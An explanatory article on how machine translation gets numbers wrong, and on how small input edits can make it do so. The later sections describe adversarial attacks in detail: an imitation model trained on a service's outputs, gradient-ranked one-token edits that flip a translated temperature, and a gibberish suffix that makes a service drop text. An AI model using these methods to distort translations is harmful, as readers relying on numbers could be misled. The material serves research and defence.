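# Small input edits that change numbers in machine translation, and the harm a wrong number can do

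## What is a numeric mistranslation, and when does an input edit cause one?

Machine translation software turns a text in one language (the source) into a text in another (the target). Yao (2026) reports in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that more than 1 billion people a month ask Google for translation help, and that they translate around 1 trillion words. Many of the texts they translate contain a dose, a price, a date or a distance.

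A numeric mistranslation is a translation in which a wrong number, unit, date or order of magnitude gives a different quantity from the source. The rest of the sentence may be correct and read well. Systems sometimes make this error on ordinary sentences. An input edit causes the error when the system translates the original sentence correctly but gets the number wrong after someone changes a single word or digit in the source.

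### How a translation system writes a sentence

Google Translate began in 2006 with statistical methods and moved to neural networks in 2016. A neural machine translation system is a large network of simple arithmetic units. Its settings come from training on millions of sentences paired with their translations. *How neural machine translation works* (Pérez-Ortiz, Forcada and Sánchez-Martínez, 2022) describes two phases. An encoder turns each source word into a list of numbers and adjusts that list to reflect the surrounding words. A decoder then writes the translation step by step. At each step, it uses the source sentence and the words it has already written to give a probability to every possible next word. The textbook comparison is with a smartphone keyboard that suggests the next word, although the keyboard has no source sentence to translate.

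A translation model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. At each step, the decoder computes p(next token | source sentence, tokens so far), the probability of each possible next token. Software can take the most probable token each time, keep several likely partial translations and extend them, or draw tokens at random according to the probabilities. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also write token by token, with the source text and the request to translate it included in their input.

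### Which models run today's services

The big providers are moving from dedicated translation models to language models, some further than others. Google brought Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to text translation in December 2025. It was announced first for the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 languages (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*), whereas Google Translate covers almost 250. The app also lets users choose "Advanced" or "Fast" translation, but "Advanced" works only for text in select languages, according to a Google notice quoted in 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for 'Advanced' or 'Fast' translations*. Businesses can choose between Gemini, a Gemini-based model specialised for translation, and a dedicated neural model, according to Google Cloud's *Translate text*. That documentation,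 parts of which date from early 2025, lists 189 languages for the dedicated model and 19 for the specialised one.

Microsoft still uses a dedicated translation model by default. In June 2026 it announced the general release of an interface that lets developers choose between a dedicated model and a language model such as GPT-5.4 (Microsoft, *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)*, 2026). AWS's *Amazon Translate Documentation* describes Amazon's product as a neural machine translation service and mentions no language model.

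DeepL, a translation company, now translates entirely with its own specialised large language models and has withdrawn its older "Classic" model from every platform. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages* (2026) reported the launch of OpenAI's free translation site on 15 January 2026, but OpenAI has not disclosed which model runs it, according to TechSpot.

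Users of these services see the input and the output, but very little in between. Even a paying developer may not know which model produced a translation. At DeepL, developers state a goal (speed or quality) and the company selects the model. DeepL reserves the right to "quietly change" that model when it expects users to benefit, so an error found in March may be gone in June, or replaced by a new one. Likewise, findings from 2021 and 2022 apply to the systems of those years and are not measurements of the services above.

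### The quantity stays, the digits may change

A correct translation keeps the quantity but may change the digits. For example, "3 pm" may become "15:00", and "15" may become "fifteen". Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, accept both as valid. Their automatic check compared the numbers in source and translation as strings of characters, so it wrongly flagged around 3% of all numbers as mismatches.

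Number localisation means rewriting a number, date or time in the target language's format without changing its value. A translation may also convert the unit, so that 100°F becomes 37.8°C after rounding. Chinese has a unit for ten thousand, 万, so "10.01 million" is correctly translated as 1001万, which looks different but is the same amount.

In the opposite and more dangerous case, a translation keeps every digit but states a different quantity. Translating "100°F" as "100°C" changes the temperature of a fever to the boiling point of water. An American "03/04/2026" means 4 March, but a German will read "03.04.2026" as 3 April. A fair test therefore has to compare values. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, where they tested two unnamed commercial services and several research models and passed an output if it gave the right number, in digits or in words.

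Their paper prints enough real failures to illustrate the main kinds of error:

- **Wrong digit.** "Two hundred and two kg" came out in Chinese as 220 kg.
- **Lost or added digit.** A sentence about 1000009 daily infections had 100009 in one commercial service's Chinese and 10009 in a research model's. In Nepali, 670 confirmed cases grew to 70700.
- **Wrong magnitude.** A research model turned 7.415 million cases into 74.15万, which is 741,500, a tenth of the true figure.
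- **Wrong unit.** Two wires of ten metres and five decimetres became, in English, wires of ten metres and five metres.
- **Wrong separator.** English groups thousands with a comma and marks decimals with a point, and German does the reverse. Both commercial services translated "9,756.001 miles" as "9.756.001 Meilen", which a German reads as more than 9.7 million miles.
- **Omission.** A watch priced at 361 yuan, in the formal characters of Chinese financial documents, cost "three hundred and one yuan" in English. The "sixty" had gone. A system can also drop a number entirely, so that "take two tablets" becomes "take tablets".

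These kinds of error overlap, since a lost zero is also an error of magnitude. One output can also contain two errors. For example, one service turned 90,638 dollars and 47 cents into what the paper glosses as 9,638 yuan and 47 cents.

### Three relations between an edit and a number

The errors above occurred without anyone editing a correctly translated sentence. To show that an edit caused an error, one has to compare the translations of the original and edited sentences. The edits of interest here are minimal edits, which change one or a few tokens in the source. Three situations are easy to confuse, and the table illustrates them with invented examples, with the translated numbers shown in English.

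| What happens | Source before and after the edit | Correct number in the new translation | Numeric mistranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit touches another word; the source number stays, but the output number changes | "The nurse gave her 15 mg" → "The doctor gave her 15 mg" | 15 mg, as before | 50 mg |
| The edit changes the source number slightly; the output number becomes something unrelated | "The bridge is 61 metres long" → "The bridge is 62 metres long" | 62 metres | 820 metres |
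| The edit changes the source number; the output number does not change | "The train leaves at 9:40" → "The train leaves at 9:50" | 9:50 | 9:40 |

In every row, the translation must state the quantity in the sentence the system actually received. The translation of the unedited sentence can reliably be used to check the number only when the edit leaves the quantity unchanged, as in the nurse and doctor example.

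Words such as "pm", "million" and "miles" are part of a quantity, so editing one can correctly change the digits in the translation even when the digits in the source stay the same. Editing "3 am" to "3 pm" should change the German from "3 Uhr" to "15 Uhr". Editing "3 million" to "3 billion" should change the Chinese from 300万 to 30亿 (亿 is a hundred million). An experimenter who only counts changed digits would record these correct translations as successful attacks.

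When an edit changes the number in the source, the number in the translation should change to match. The error to look for is a translated number that matches neither version of the source. Wang and colleagues tested such edits by keeping a sentence fixed and filling its number slot with many random numbers of the same format. They regard the resulting sentences as "adversarial" examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model fails) because the numbers are small variations of one another.

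Tests for instability can miss errors in which the translation should change but doesn't, because the system appears stable. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an October 2020 report of such an error, involving a word rather than a number. Somebody changed "win" to "lost" in an English sentence about an election, and Google Translate returned the same Chinese sentence both times, in which the candidate had won. The numerical equivalent would be a departure time that is changed in the source but stays the same in the translation.

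The same paper shows that the usual test of an edit's effect can mislead. The test compares the translation of the edited sentence with a human reference translation of the original sentence. In one of the paper's Chinese examples, a supposedly harmless substitution changed "high and new technologies" to "high-level leadership". The system translated the new wording more or less faithfully, but its score against the old reference fell from 39.20 to 2.86 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs up to 100. Zhang and colleagues propose translating the output back into the source language and comparing the result with the edited sentence, which removes the need for a new human reference.

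Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the computations in a neural network are smooth, so a slight change in the input values does not greatly change the result, and similar sentences should ideally get similar translations. But the system has to choose one token or another, so a small change in probabilities can change the number it writes. Suppose (with invented figures) that after "gave her" the token "15" has a probability of 0.46 and "50" a probability of 0.44. If an edit elsewhere in the sentence moves 0.02 from "15" to "50", a system that takes the most probable token now writes 50. Smoothness may also help to explain the stuck train time, since the same token can remain the most probable in two nearly identical sentences.

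A single before-and-after pair is still weak evidence that the edit caused the error. The system must also translate the original sentence correctly each time it is resubmitted. Google Cloud notes that Gemini's output can vary slightly even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero and the model always selects the most probable token. If the provider replaces the model between the two requests, the comparison can't show whether the edit caused the error. It is sensible to submit both versions several times, close together.

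### Why the sentence gives no warning

Amrhein and Sennrich print a German sentence saying that a musician named Green left a band in 1970, three years after its founding. One English version is fluent but changes the year: "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." They drew 100 random translations from their own model and used an automatic quality score to choose among them, so the example shows that a model can make this error but not how often everyday translation services do.

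Fluency is little help in spotting a wrong number. After "Green left the band in", 1970 and 1980 fit equally well, and no later word has to agree with the year. The decoder builds on whatever it has already written, so it can finish the sentence as smoothly after a wrong number as after a right one. A wrong verb or a garbled phrase, by contrast, often spoils the grammar and makes a reader suspicious.

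That leaves readers with only general knowledge for spotting a wrong number. Few people would believe that Sydney and Washington are 9.7 million miles apart, the distance given in that German sentence about miles. A watch priced at 301 yuan instead of 361 would not seem suspicious. Someone who knew when the band had formed could catch the error about Green, but people mostly use translations to learn things they don't already know.

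A reader who has the source text can do slightly better, because digits are often legible even in a language the reader doesn't know. Comparing digits works when both texts have "40", but not when the source spells the number out, uses Nepali digits or counts in 万. A correct conversion, such as 37.8 for 100 (Fahrenheit to Celsius), also looks like a mistake. Wang and colleagues write that wrong numbers "can be inconspicuous to users". This is plausible for the reasons above, but their experiments measured system output, not what readers noticed.

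## Why do translation systems get numbers wrong at all?

Translating a number can take more than copying its digits. The system may have to swap a comma for a point, regroup millions into ten-thousands, work out a value from words, or change to another set of digits. Each of these steps can introduce its own kind of error.

Most of the failures below come from tests by Wang and colleagues, who saw only each system's inputs and outputs. They qualify many of their explanations with "probably" or "may" and leave their proposed remedies for later work to test. Other researchers have since run controlled experiments relevant to some of these explanations, though mostly on arithmetic rather than translation.

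### Long numbers in uneven pieces

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from small units and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often in a large body of text. Common words stay whole and rare ones break into parts. Where a number is cut depends on which strings of digits were frequent in that text. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives an example in which 12345 may stay whole while 12346 may be split into "123" and "46". In 12346, the token "123" stands for 12,300, but it would stand for 123,000 if one more digit followed.

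Wang and colleagues suggest that uneven pieces make learning harder because the model has to keep track of how they depend on one another. They also found that systems tend to drop or add digits when the same digit repeats. Their examples include the two shortened versions of 1000009 (100009 and 10009) and a research model that translated 518889 from Nepali as 51889, dropping one 8. The paper doesn't show how these systems split the numbers, so the link between splitting and lost digits is conjecture.

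It is easy to see how such a link could work, though. Suppose a tokeniser cuts numbers into threes from the left (an illustration, not the tokeniser of any system in those tests):

- 1000009 becomes 100 | 000 | 9
- 100009 becomes 100 | 009
- 10009 becomes 100 | 09

All three numbers start with the token "100", so a system that has written "100" can still produce a million, a hundred thousand or ten thousand, depending on what it writes next.

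*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation for lost repeats. They studied transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and proved that, under certain assumptions, a model's internal representation of a long sequence comes arbitrarily close to its representation of the same sequence with the last token repeated once more. At some length, the computer's precision is too limited to represent the difference. When they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. But 1000009 has only five zeros in a row, and the proof covers models without a separate encoder, so applying it to this error is a stretch.

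Newer models mostly avoid cuts that depend on frequency. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. But the same paper cites a 2024 finding by Singh and Strouse that cutting numbers into groups of three digits from the left hurts arithmetic, while cutting from the right improves it. Cutting from the right turns 1000009 into 1 | 000 | 009, which matches how people group thousands.

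Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested whether splitting numbers into tokens matters more in what a model reads or in what it writes. They trained small models from scratch on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578. Some models wrote the answer as one token and others as three, one for each digit. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right either way, since (1/10)³ = 1/1000. But during training, a model that writes three tokens gets a separate correction for each digit, while a model that writes "578" as one token gets a single correction that doesn't indicate which digit was wrong.

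Models that wrote digit by digit learned more quickly and reliably than models that wrote whole numbers, however the input sums were split. But in the best runs, models that read single digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9% accuracy, and models that read whole numbers and wrote single digits reached 98.6%. Only the models that used whole numbers for both lagged, at 85.3%. The way a model writes numbers therefore seems to affect how reliably it learns more than the best accuracy it can reach. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes a related experiment on six-digit addition, in which a model with three-digit tokens learned regularities such as whether a number is even, but a model with a single token for most six-digit numbers did not.

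Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, seem to find the opposite. They gave commercial and open models the same sums in different scripts and formats, and found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per digit rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of their four large models known to make each digit a separate token, did badly on numbers with separators. But those models also differ in size, training data and many other ways, and Reddy and colleagues say that splitting alone can't account for Gemini's results. Baeumel and colleagues changed only the splitting, so their experiment is better evidence about cause, although their models were tiny and only did three-digit addition. Neither experiment shows how much splitting matters when a system only has to translate a number, not calculate with it.

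Language models' arithmetic errors suggest that they handle numbers as strings of digits. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B, a small open model, added several numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. A model that stored numbers as quantities would probably miss by a small amount. Llama's wrong answers looked almost right but could be off by exactly 10 or 100.

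### Commas and points

The distance of 9,756.001 miles should have become 9.756,001 in German. The two commercial services changed only the comma, which gave 9.756.001. A German number has only one decimal mark, so both points read as thousands separators:

9,756,001 ÷ 9,756.001 = 1,000

The error is harder to see when a number contains only one separator. In German, the services left a disease's reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) as "between 9.718 and 9.911", which reads as nearly ten thousand infections per patient. In the other direction, all three systems tested translated a German flight time of "85,619 Stunden", a little under 86 hours, as "85,619 hours", which is almost ten years. The danger lies in decimals with exactly three digits after the mark, because they look like thousands, whereas nobody would read "2.75" as 275.

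Wang and colleagues think systems probably saw too few examples of separators changing between languages. Findings by Reddy and colleagues offer some support for this. In the training collections they sampled, about 63% of formatted numbers followed the English convention and under 7% followed the German one. Many of the digit groups separated by points were things like internet addresses rather than quantities. When they asked models to answer sums in the same format as the question, the German format gave the worst results of the six they tried.

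Ignorance of the formatting rules may not be the main cause of these errors. Reddy and colleagues improved performance by 20–60% by showing the models two worked examples in the right format, whereas describing the separators in words hardly helped. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested five small models translating between English and German. Adding the rules for separators, dates and clock times to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 50.3% to 53.3%. For numbers from English into German, the best model scored 92.2% without the rules and 91.7% with them.

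Some apparent separator errors are scoring errors. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used script for marking maths answers in several languages. The script deleted commas and treated every point as a decimal mark, so it read a correct French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. Correcting the script for French formats raised GPT-5's French score by about 10%. Wang and colleagues checked the wrong translations by hand, so the separator failures above don't have this problem.

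### Millions, 万 and 亿

English has a new unit word for every three zeros (thousand, million, billion), while Chinese has one for every four (万 is 10⁴ and 亿 is 10⁸). Translating between them requires a small calculation, called large-unit conversion. The system has to multiply the figure in front of the unit by 100 to get from millions to 万, and divide it by 100 to get from millions to 亿.

Two commercial services went wrong on "100.01 million cases". The correct working is:

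100.01 million = 100,010,000 = 100,000,000 + 10,000 = 1亿1万

One service wrote 1.001亿:

1.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,100,000, or 100.1 million

The correct decimal would have been 1.0001亿, so the service lost a zero and added 90,000 cases. The other service wrote 1亿1001万:

100,000,000 + 1,001 × 10,000 = 110,010,000, or 110.01 million

That is ten million cases too many. Every digit in both outputs is a 1 or a 0, as in the source, so a reader glancing between them will notice nothing odd. The research model that turned 7.415 million into 74.15万 made the simpler mistake of multiplying 7.415 by 10 instead of 100.

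Wang and colleagues suggest that an error can arise in either the figure or the unit word. *NUMCoT* (2024) tested language models on converting between numerals and words, and found that most errors came from giving a digit the wrong magnitude, such as reading a 6 in the hundred-millions place as billions. Others came from mishandling zeros.

In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that large units were the weakest category overall for the language models they tested. They argue that such models learn patterns in text but "do not possess the ability to perform unit conversions". They didn't run an experiment to isolate this, and their own results cast doubt on it. From Chinese into English, one model got 98.9% of large units right and another got 11.1%. A model that couldn't convert units should not come close to 99% unless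 it had memorised nearly every case. Much of the trouble seems to lie in naming the magnitude. Asked to work step by step through a sentence about a company's earnings, Llama 3.1 8B correctly wrote 1000亿 as 100,000,000,000 but then labelled it "1 billion" instead of 100 billion.

### Numbers written as words

The formal number characters in Chinese financial documents are harder to alter by hand than the everyday ones. To translate the price of the watch, 叁佰陆拾壹 yuan, a system has to work out:

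叁 (3) × 佰 (100) + 陆 (6) × 拾 (10) + 壹 (1) = 361

The commercial service that output 301 left out the middle term. A research model kept only the final character and translated the price as "one dollar".

Ordinary English number words also cause trouble. "Ninety thousand six hundred thirty-eight" has no word for the empty thousands place, but Chinese needs the gap:

| Version | Structure in Chinese | Value |
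|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9万, no thousands, 6 hundreds, 3 tens, 8 | 90,638 |
| One commercial service | 9万, 6 thousands, 3 hundreds, 8 tens, 8 | 96,388 |
| The other commercial service | 9 thousands, 6 hundreds, 3 tens, 8 | 9,638 |

In the first wrong version, the digits after the 9 have moved one place to the left and the last 8 appears twice. In the second, the 9 has moved from the ten-thousands place to the thousands place. Both errors look like the result of a missing zero, although nobody has looked inside the services to confirm it.

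Word order can cause similar errors. Chinese puts the denominator first, so "five sixths" is literally "of six parts, five". Tang and colleagues found that models sometimes translated "five out of six unsafe signals" as "six out of five".

Number words had the lowest pass rates in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who think this is probably because people seldom write numbers as words, which leaves too few examples to learn from. Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Reddy and colleagues had models convert numbers from other scripts into ordinary digits. Chinese digit characters were more common than Tamil digits in the training text they sampled (0.3% of all digits against 0.1%), yet GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both converted every Tamil number correctly, while GPT-4o converted only 80% of the Chinese numbers correctly and Llama 3.3 only 20%.

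The newest models may have largely overcome the problem. *LastWords* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on number names produced by hand-built grammars. The model made almost no errors, and the paper traces the few that remained to bugs in the test. This is strong evidence that a current model can learn how a system of number words fits together, but weaker evidence about translation, where the model must also handle the rest of the sentence.

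### Nepali digits

Nepali has its own digits, and 670 is written ६७०. One commercial service turned that number into 70700, dropping the 6 and repeating the other digits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the system was converting each digit instead of copying it, and that it had too little Nepali text to learn the conversion well. They didn't test this by training a system on more Nepali, and their results show that the amount of data isn't the only factor. Tamil also has relatively little training text, but it had the highest pass rates of the four languages they paired with English.

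Reading these digits no longer seems difficult for large models. All four large models tested by Reddy and colleagues correctly converted every number in Devanagari, the script used for Nepali, into ordinary digits. However, average accuracy on sums fell by 66–87% when the digits came from scripts other than the usual one. The conversion test also covered only native digits to ordinary ones, while the error with 670 occurred in the opposite direction.

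Native digits can also cause scoring errors. Peter and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models scored poorly on Bengali maths questions mainly because they often answered in Bengali digits, which the marking script didn't convert.

### Billions, lakhs and crores

Languages name large numbers differently, and some of the words look alike but mean different amounts. In modern English a billion is a thousand million (the short scale), but in German a "Billion" is a million million (the long scale), and the word for an English billion is "Milliarde". Indian English and many South Asian languages count in lakhs (a hundred thousand) and crores (ten million), and they group digits to match, so 922,436 is written 9,22,436.

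| Value | English | German | Chinese | South Asian units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | hundred thousand | hunderttausend | 10万 | 1 lakh |
| 10,000,000 | ten million | zehn Millionen | 1000万 | 1 crore |
| 1,000,000,000 | billion | Milliarde | 10亿 | 100 crore |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | trillion | Billion | 1万亿 | 1 lakh crore |

A system that copies "billion" into German as "Billion" makes the amount a thousand times too large, because the German word means "trillion". The identical spelling would make this mistake easy to make and hard to notice. The risk is inferred from the vocabulary rather than from a documented failure. Wang and colleagues used "hundred", "thousand", "million" and "trillion" in their tests of number words but not "billion", and their paper shows no German error of this kind.

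The nearest evidence on lakh comes from speech recognition. *SpeakPay* (2026) describes a system that transcribes spoken Nepali payments. Its most common number error was a missing or extra zero, as when 650000 became 65000. The paper links this error to confusion between "hajaar" (thousand) and "laakh", which it attributes to how the words sound. That cause wouldn't affect a system that reads text.

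### Why a small edit can tip the result

An edit elsewhere in the sentence can also change the number in the translation. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, made trivial changes to source sentences and found unexpected changes in the translation in 26% of cases for an older type of network and 19% for a transformer. They counted changes of every kind, not only wrong numbers.

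The likely reason is a near-tie between two tokens, as in the invented example of 15 and 50 mg. A model gives each possible next token a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities. For any two tokens a and b, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores:

p(a) / p(b) = e^(z_a − z_b)

If the scores of the top two tokens differ by 3, the first is about 20 times as probable as the second, and a small change in the scores won't alter their order. If they differ by 0.1, the first is only about 1.1 times as probable, and a small change is enough to reverse the order.

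The token that becomes the most probable after an edit needn't be wrong in itself. Suppose a system is translating "The firm sold 120 million shares" into Chinese, and someone changes "firm" to "company". Both 1.2亿 and 12000万 are correct translations of "120 million". The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, and the system always takes the most probable option.

| Step | "The firm sold…" | "The company sold…" |
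|---|---|---|
| Start of the number | "1" 0.47, "12" 0.45 | "1" 0.45, "12" 0.47 |
| What follows | after "1": ".2亿" 0.93 | after "12": "亿" 0.55, "000万" 0.38 |
| Result | 1.2亿, or 120 million | 12亿, or 1.2 billion |

The edit changed the probabilities by only 0.02 in each direction, but it made the system start with "12". That start could still have led to the correct 12000万, but the system was less reliable after it and wrote a number ten times too large.

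Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with a different disturbance, rounding inside the computer. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, they ran the same models on the same prompts in two number formats that round slightly differently. The software always took the most probable token, yet between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and task. On one set of 100 maths problems, 59 pairs of outputs diverged, and in 30 of those the top two tokens had been exactly tied. Where the outputs agreed, the gap between the top two tokens' scores was typically about 5.9. A single different token often changed much of what came after it, and 24 of the 59 pairs differed in length.

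Du and colleagues also tested an intervention: when the top two scores were nearly equal, they recalculated the last step more precisely. On one type of chip, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, which is better evidence than a correlation that near-ties cause many of the differences. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), another study of rounding, reports the same pattern. The median gap between the top two scores was 0.125 where outputs first diverged (odds of about 1.1 to 1) and 3.12 across all positions (about 23 to 1). About 8% of all positions had a gap of 0.25 or less, so a text of 30 tokens would have two or three of them.

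Applying these results to edits in the source is an inference. Changing a word disturbs the scores far more than rounding does, so it may also change the top choice where the gap is larger. Neither study looked separately at the tokens that make up translated numbers, but there is good reason to expect small gaps there, because the model must choose between a comma and a point, 1.001 and 1.0001, or 万 and 亿. Researchers could easily check this with an open model by recording the gaps at each number, editing the sentence, and seeing whether the numbers that change are mostly those where the gap was small before the edit.

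## How do researchers find a one-token edit that changes a translated number?

When two tokens are nearly tied, a single edit may produce a wrong number, but finding that edit by trial and error takes too long. In a system with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, a 20-token English sentence has about 655,000 possible one-token replacements and about 200 billion two-token ones. Researchers therefore use the model's internal calculations to rank the edits and test only the most promising ones.

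The clearest example involving a number comes from *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020). Wallace, Stern and Song attacked the English–German services of Google, Bing and Systran as they were in April 2020. They trained a copy of each service, searched the copy for edits that caused a chosen error, and then tried those edits on the real service.

### Copying the service

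Ranking edits requires a model's probabilities and internal settings, which the translation services don't reveal. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained an imitation model, which learns to behave like a service from its outputs. They had each service translate about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection into German, then trained a standard transformer on the resulting pairs.

The copies translated almost as well as the originals. On a news test, Google scored 32.0 BLEU and its imitation 31.5, Bing scored 32.9 against 32.4, and Systran 27.8 against 27.6. An attacker also needs the copy to make the same choices as the original, including the same mistakes, so Wallace and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair's outputs and found scores of 65.6 to 69.0 BLEU. For comparison, two models they trained on the same data from different random starting points had an overlap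 of 62.1 BLEU in a separate test.

Copying was also cheap. The researchers estimated that the translations would cost $6,000 from Bing and about $12,800 from Google at the official prices at the time. Collecting them from a free public web page with rented computers would cost about $10, not counting the cost of training the model.

### Ranking the edits

An attacker who has a copy of the translation model picks a token in the current translation and a wrong token to replace it. This attack is called a targeted flip. The attacker measures progress with a loss, L = −log p(wrong token), which falls as the wrong token becomes more probable.

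The model represents each source token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient, g, gives the slope of the loss for each number in that list: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a candidate replacement, the loss after the swap is roughly:

L(after) ≈ L(before) + (e′ − e) · g

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. This is a first-order approximation because it uses the slope and ignores curvature. At a given position, e · g is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank the candidates by e′ · g alone and look for the lowest value. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce the gradients for every position.

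Here is a toy case with invented figures and embeddings of only two numbers (real ones are much longer). The source contains the token "100", with e = (1.0, 1.0), and the gradient there is g = (0.5, −1.0). The wrong output token, "22", has a probability of 2%, which gives a loss of 3.9. For the candidate "102":

e′ · g = 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.6 × (−1.0) = −1.4

Since e · g = −0.5, the estimated change in the loss is −1.4 + 0.5 = −0.9, which would lower the loss from 3.9 to 3.0.

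| Replacement for "100" | e′ | e′ · g | Estimated loss | Actual loss when run | Actual probability of "22" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "101" | (0.8, 1.2) | −0.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.5% |
| "102" | (0.4, 1.6) | −1.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| "104" | (−0.6, 2.0) | −2.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.5% |

The formula ranks "104" first, but running the model shows that "104" makes the wrong token slightly less likely and that "102" works. The slope is reliable only for tiny steps, and replacing one token with another is a large step.

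In an earlier paper, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) used the same kind of formula to choose single-letter changes and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimates put the sentences in exactly the right order. Such estimates are accurate enough to narrow down the candidate edits, but not to identify the best one.

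Wallace and colleagues ran the 50 best-ranked candidates at each position through the imitation model and kept the replacement with the lowest actual loss. For a sentence of 20 tokens, that means about 1,000 runs instead of 655,000. They report that testing at least 10 candidates was critical to getting strong results. If the wrong token still didn't appear, they kept the best replacement and repeated the search on the edited sentence.

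### From 100°F to 22°C

Google translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" correctly, leaving the temperature as 100°F in the German. Wallace and colleagues set "22°C" as the wrong output, and their search replaced "100" with "102". Google's German then gave the temperature as over 22°C. The correct conversion is:

(102 − 32) × 5/9 = 38.9°C

A temperature of 22°C is about 72°F, which is comfortable for a room. The rest of the German sentence did not change, so it still described the speaker as dying and calling for help.

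The edit changed the number in the source, so the translation should have given 102°F or 38.9°C. Google instead wrote 22°C, which matches neither the edited temperature nor the original. It kept Fahrenheit in the first translation but switched to Celsius in the second. The imitation model made the same mistake on a similar sentence, "Save me it's over 102°F", which suggests that it learned this weakness from Google's translations.

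### How often the attack worked

To measure success rates, Wallace and colleagues took 200 sentences from a news test set. In each, they picked a random word in the German translation that had an antonym in a German dictionary database, and tried to make the translation use the antonym instead. They barred the search from simply inserting the English for that antonym, or a synonym of it, into the source. The transfer rate is the share of edits successful on the imitation model that also succeeded on the real service. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all sentences in which the attack worked from start to finish:

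| Service | Success on the imitation model | Source tokens changed | Transfer rate | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23% | 18% |

These rates are for flipping words to their antonyms. The temperature example was hand-picked, and the paper gives no success rate for numbers. Most of these attacks also changed more than one token, since 10–13% of a 20-token sentence is two or three tokens.

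Attacks found with the imitation models transferred to Google more often than attacks found with an ordinary translation model that Wallace and colleagues had trained on public data. Only 8.8% of the successful attacks on the ordinary model transferred.

It is hard to say whether numbers would be easier or harder to change than words. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack succeeded more than ten times as often when the wrong word it was trying to produce was the model's second choice as when it was the hundredth. If the model rates 15 and 50 as almost equally likely, turning one into the other should be fairly easy, but forcing a particular unlikely number should be hard. Producing any wrong number at all should be easier than either.

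Another of the 2020 attacks could remove numbers. Wallace and colleagues found a string of odd tokens to place after an ordinary sentence. In 76 of 100 tests, Bing left out both the string and whatever followed it. The lost text included a time, 6pm, in one example and a code containing digits in another. The string is several tokens long and looks like gibberish, so a reader of the source would notice it, unlike a change from 100 to 102.

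### Motives and disclosure

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might want to get past fake-news filters or make a service produce offensive text that embarrasses its provider. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention a more sympathetic motive, protecting privacy by making sensitive information harder to translate. They also warn that someone could distort a text by making the translation drop a word such as "not" or "kidding".

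Neither paper discusses a motive for changing numbers, but a seller might do it to mislead foreign buyers. The seller could publish accurate terms in one language, knowing that a popular translation service will show those buyers a different price or quantity. The error would look like the service's fault. This would work only if buyers used that service and it hadn't changed since the seller tested it. Neither paper reports a case of anyone doing this.

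Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to all three companies and sent them a proposed defence. They say they made the examples "somewhat ludicrous" on purpose. They deleted their imitation models and the data used to train them, but published the attack code.

Wallace and colleagues' defence makes a translation service harder to imitate. For each sentence, the service generates 100 alternative translations and returns one that is still good but would push an imitation model's training in the wrong direction. At its strongest setting, this cut the transfer rate of one kind of attack from 38% to 27%. It can't reduce the rate to zero, because attacks also transfer between models that were never copied from each other. When the researchers trained two models on separate halves of the same data, 11.5% of attacks on one worked on the other. The defence also needs extra computing for every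 sentence and slightly lowers the quality of the service's translations.

### Targeted attacks before and after 2020

In 2018, Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced two kinds of targeted attack on translation, one that removes a chosen word from the output and one that replaces it with another chosen word. They had full access to the models they attacked, which read text character by character. To remove a word, their method changed an average of 1.9 characters in both French and German sentences, while random changes needed 7.7 in French and 6.5 in German.

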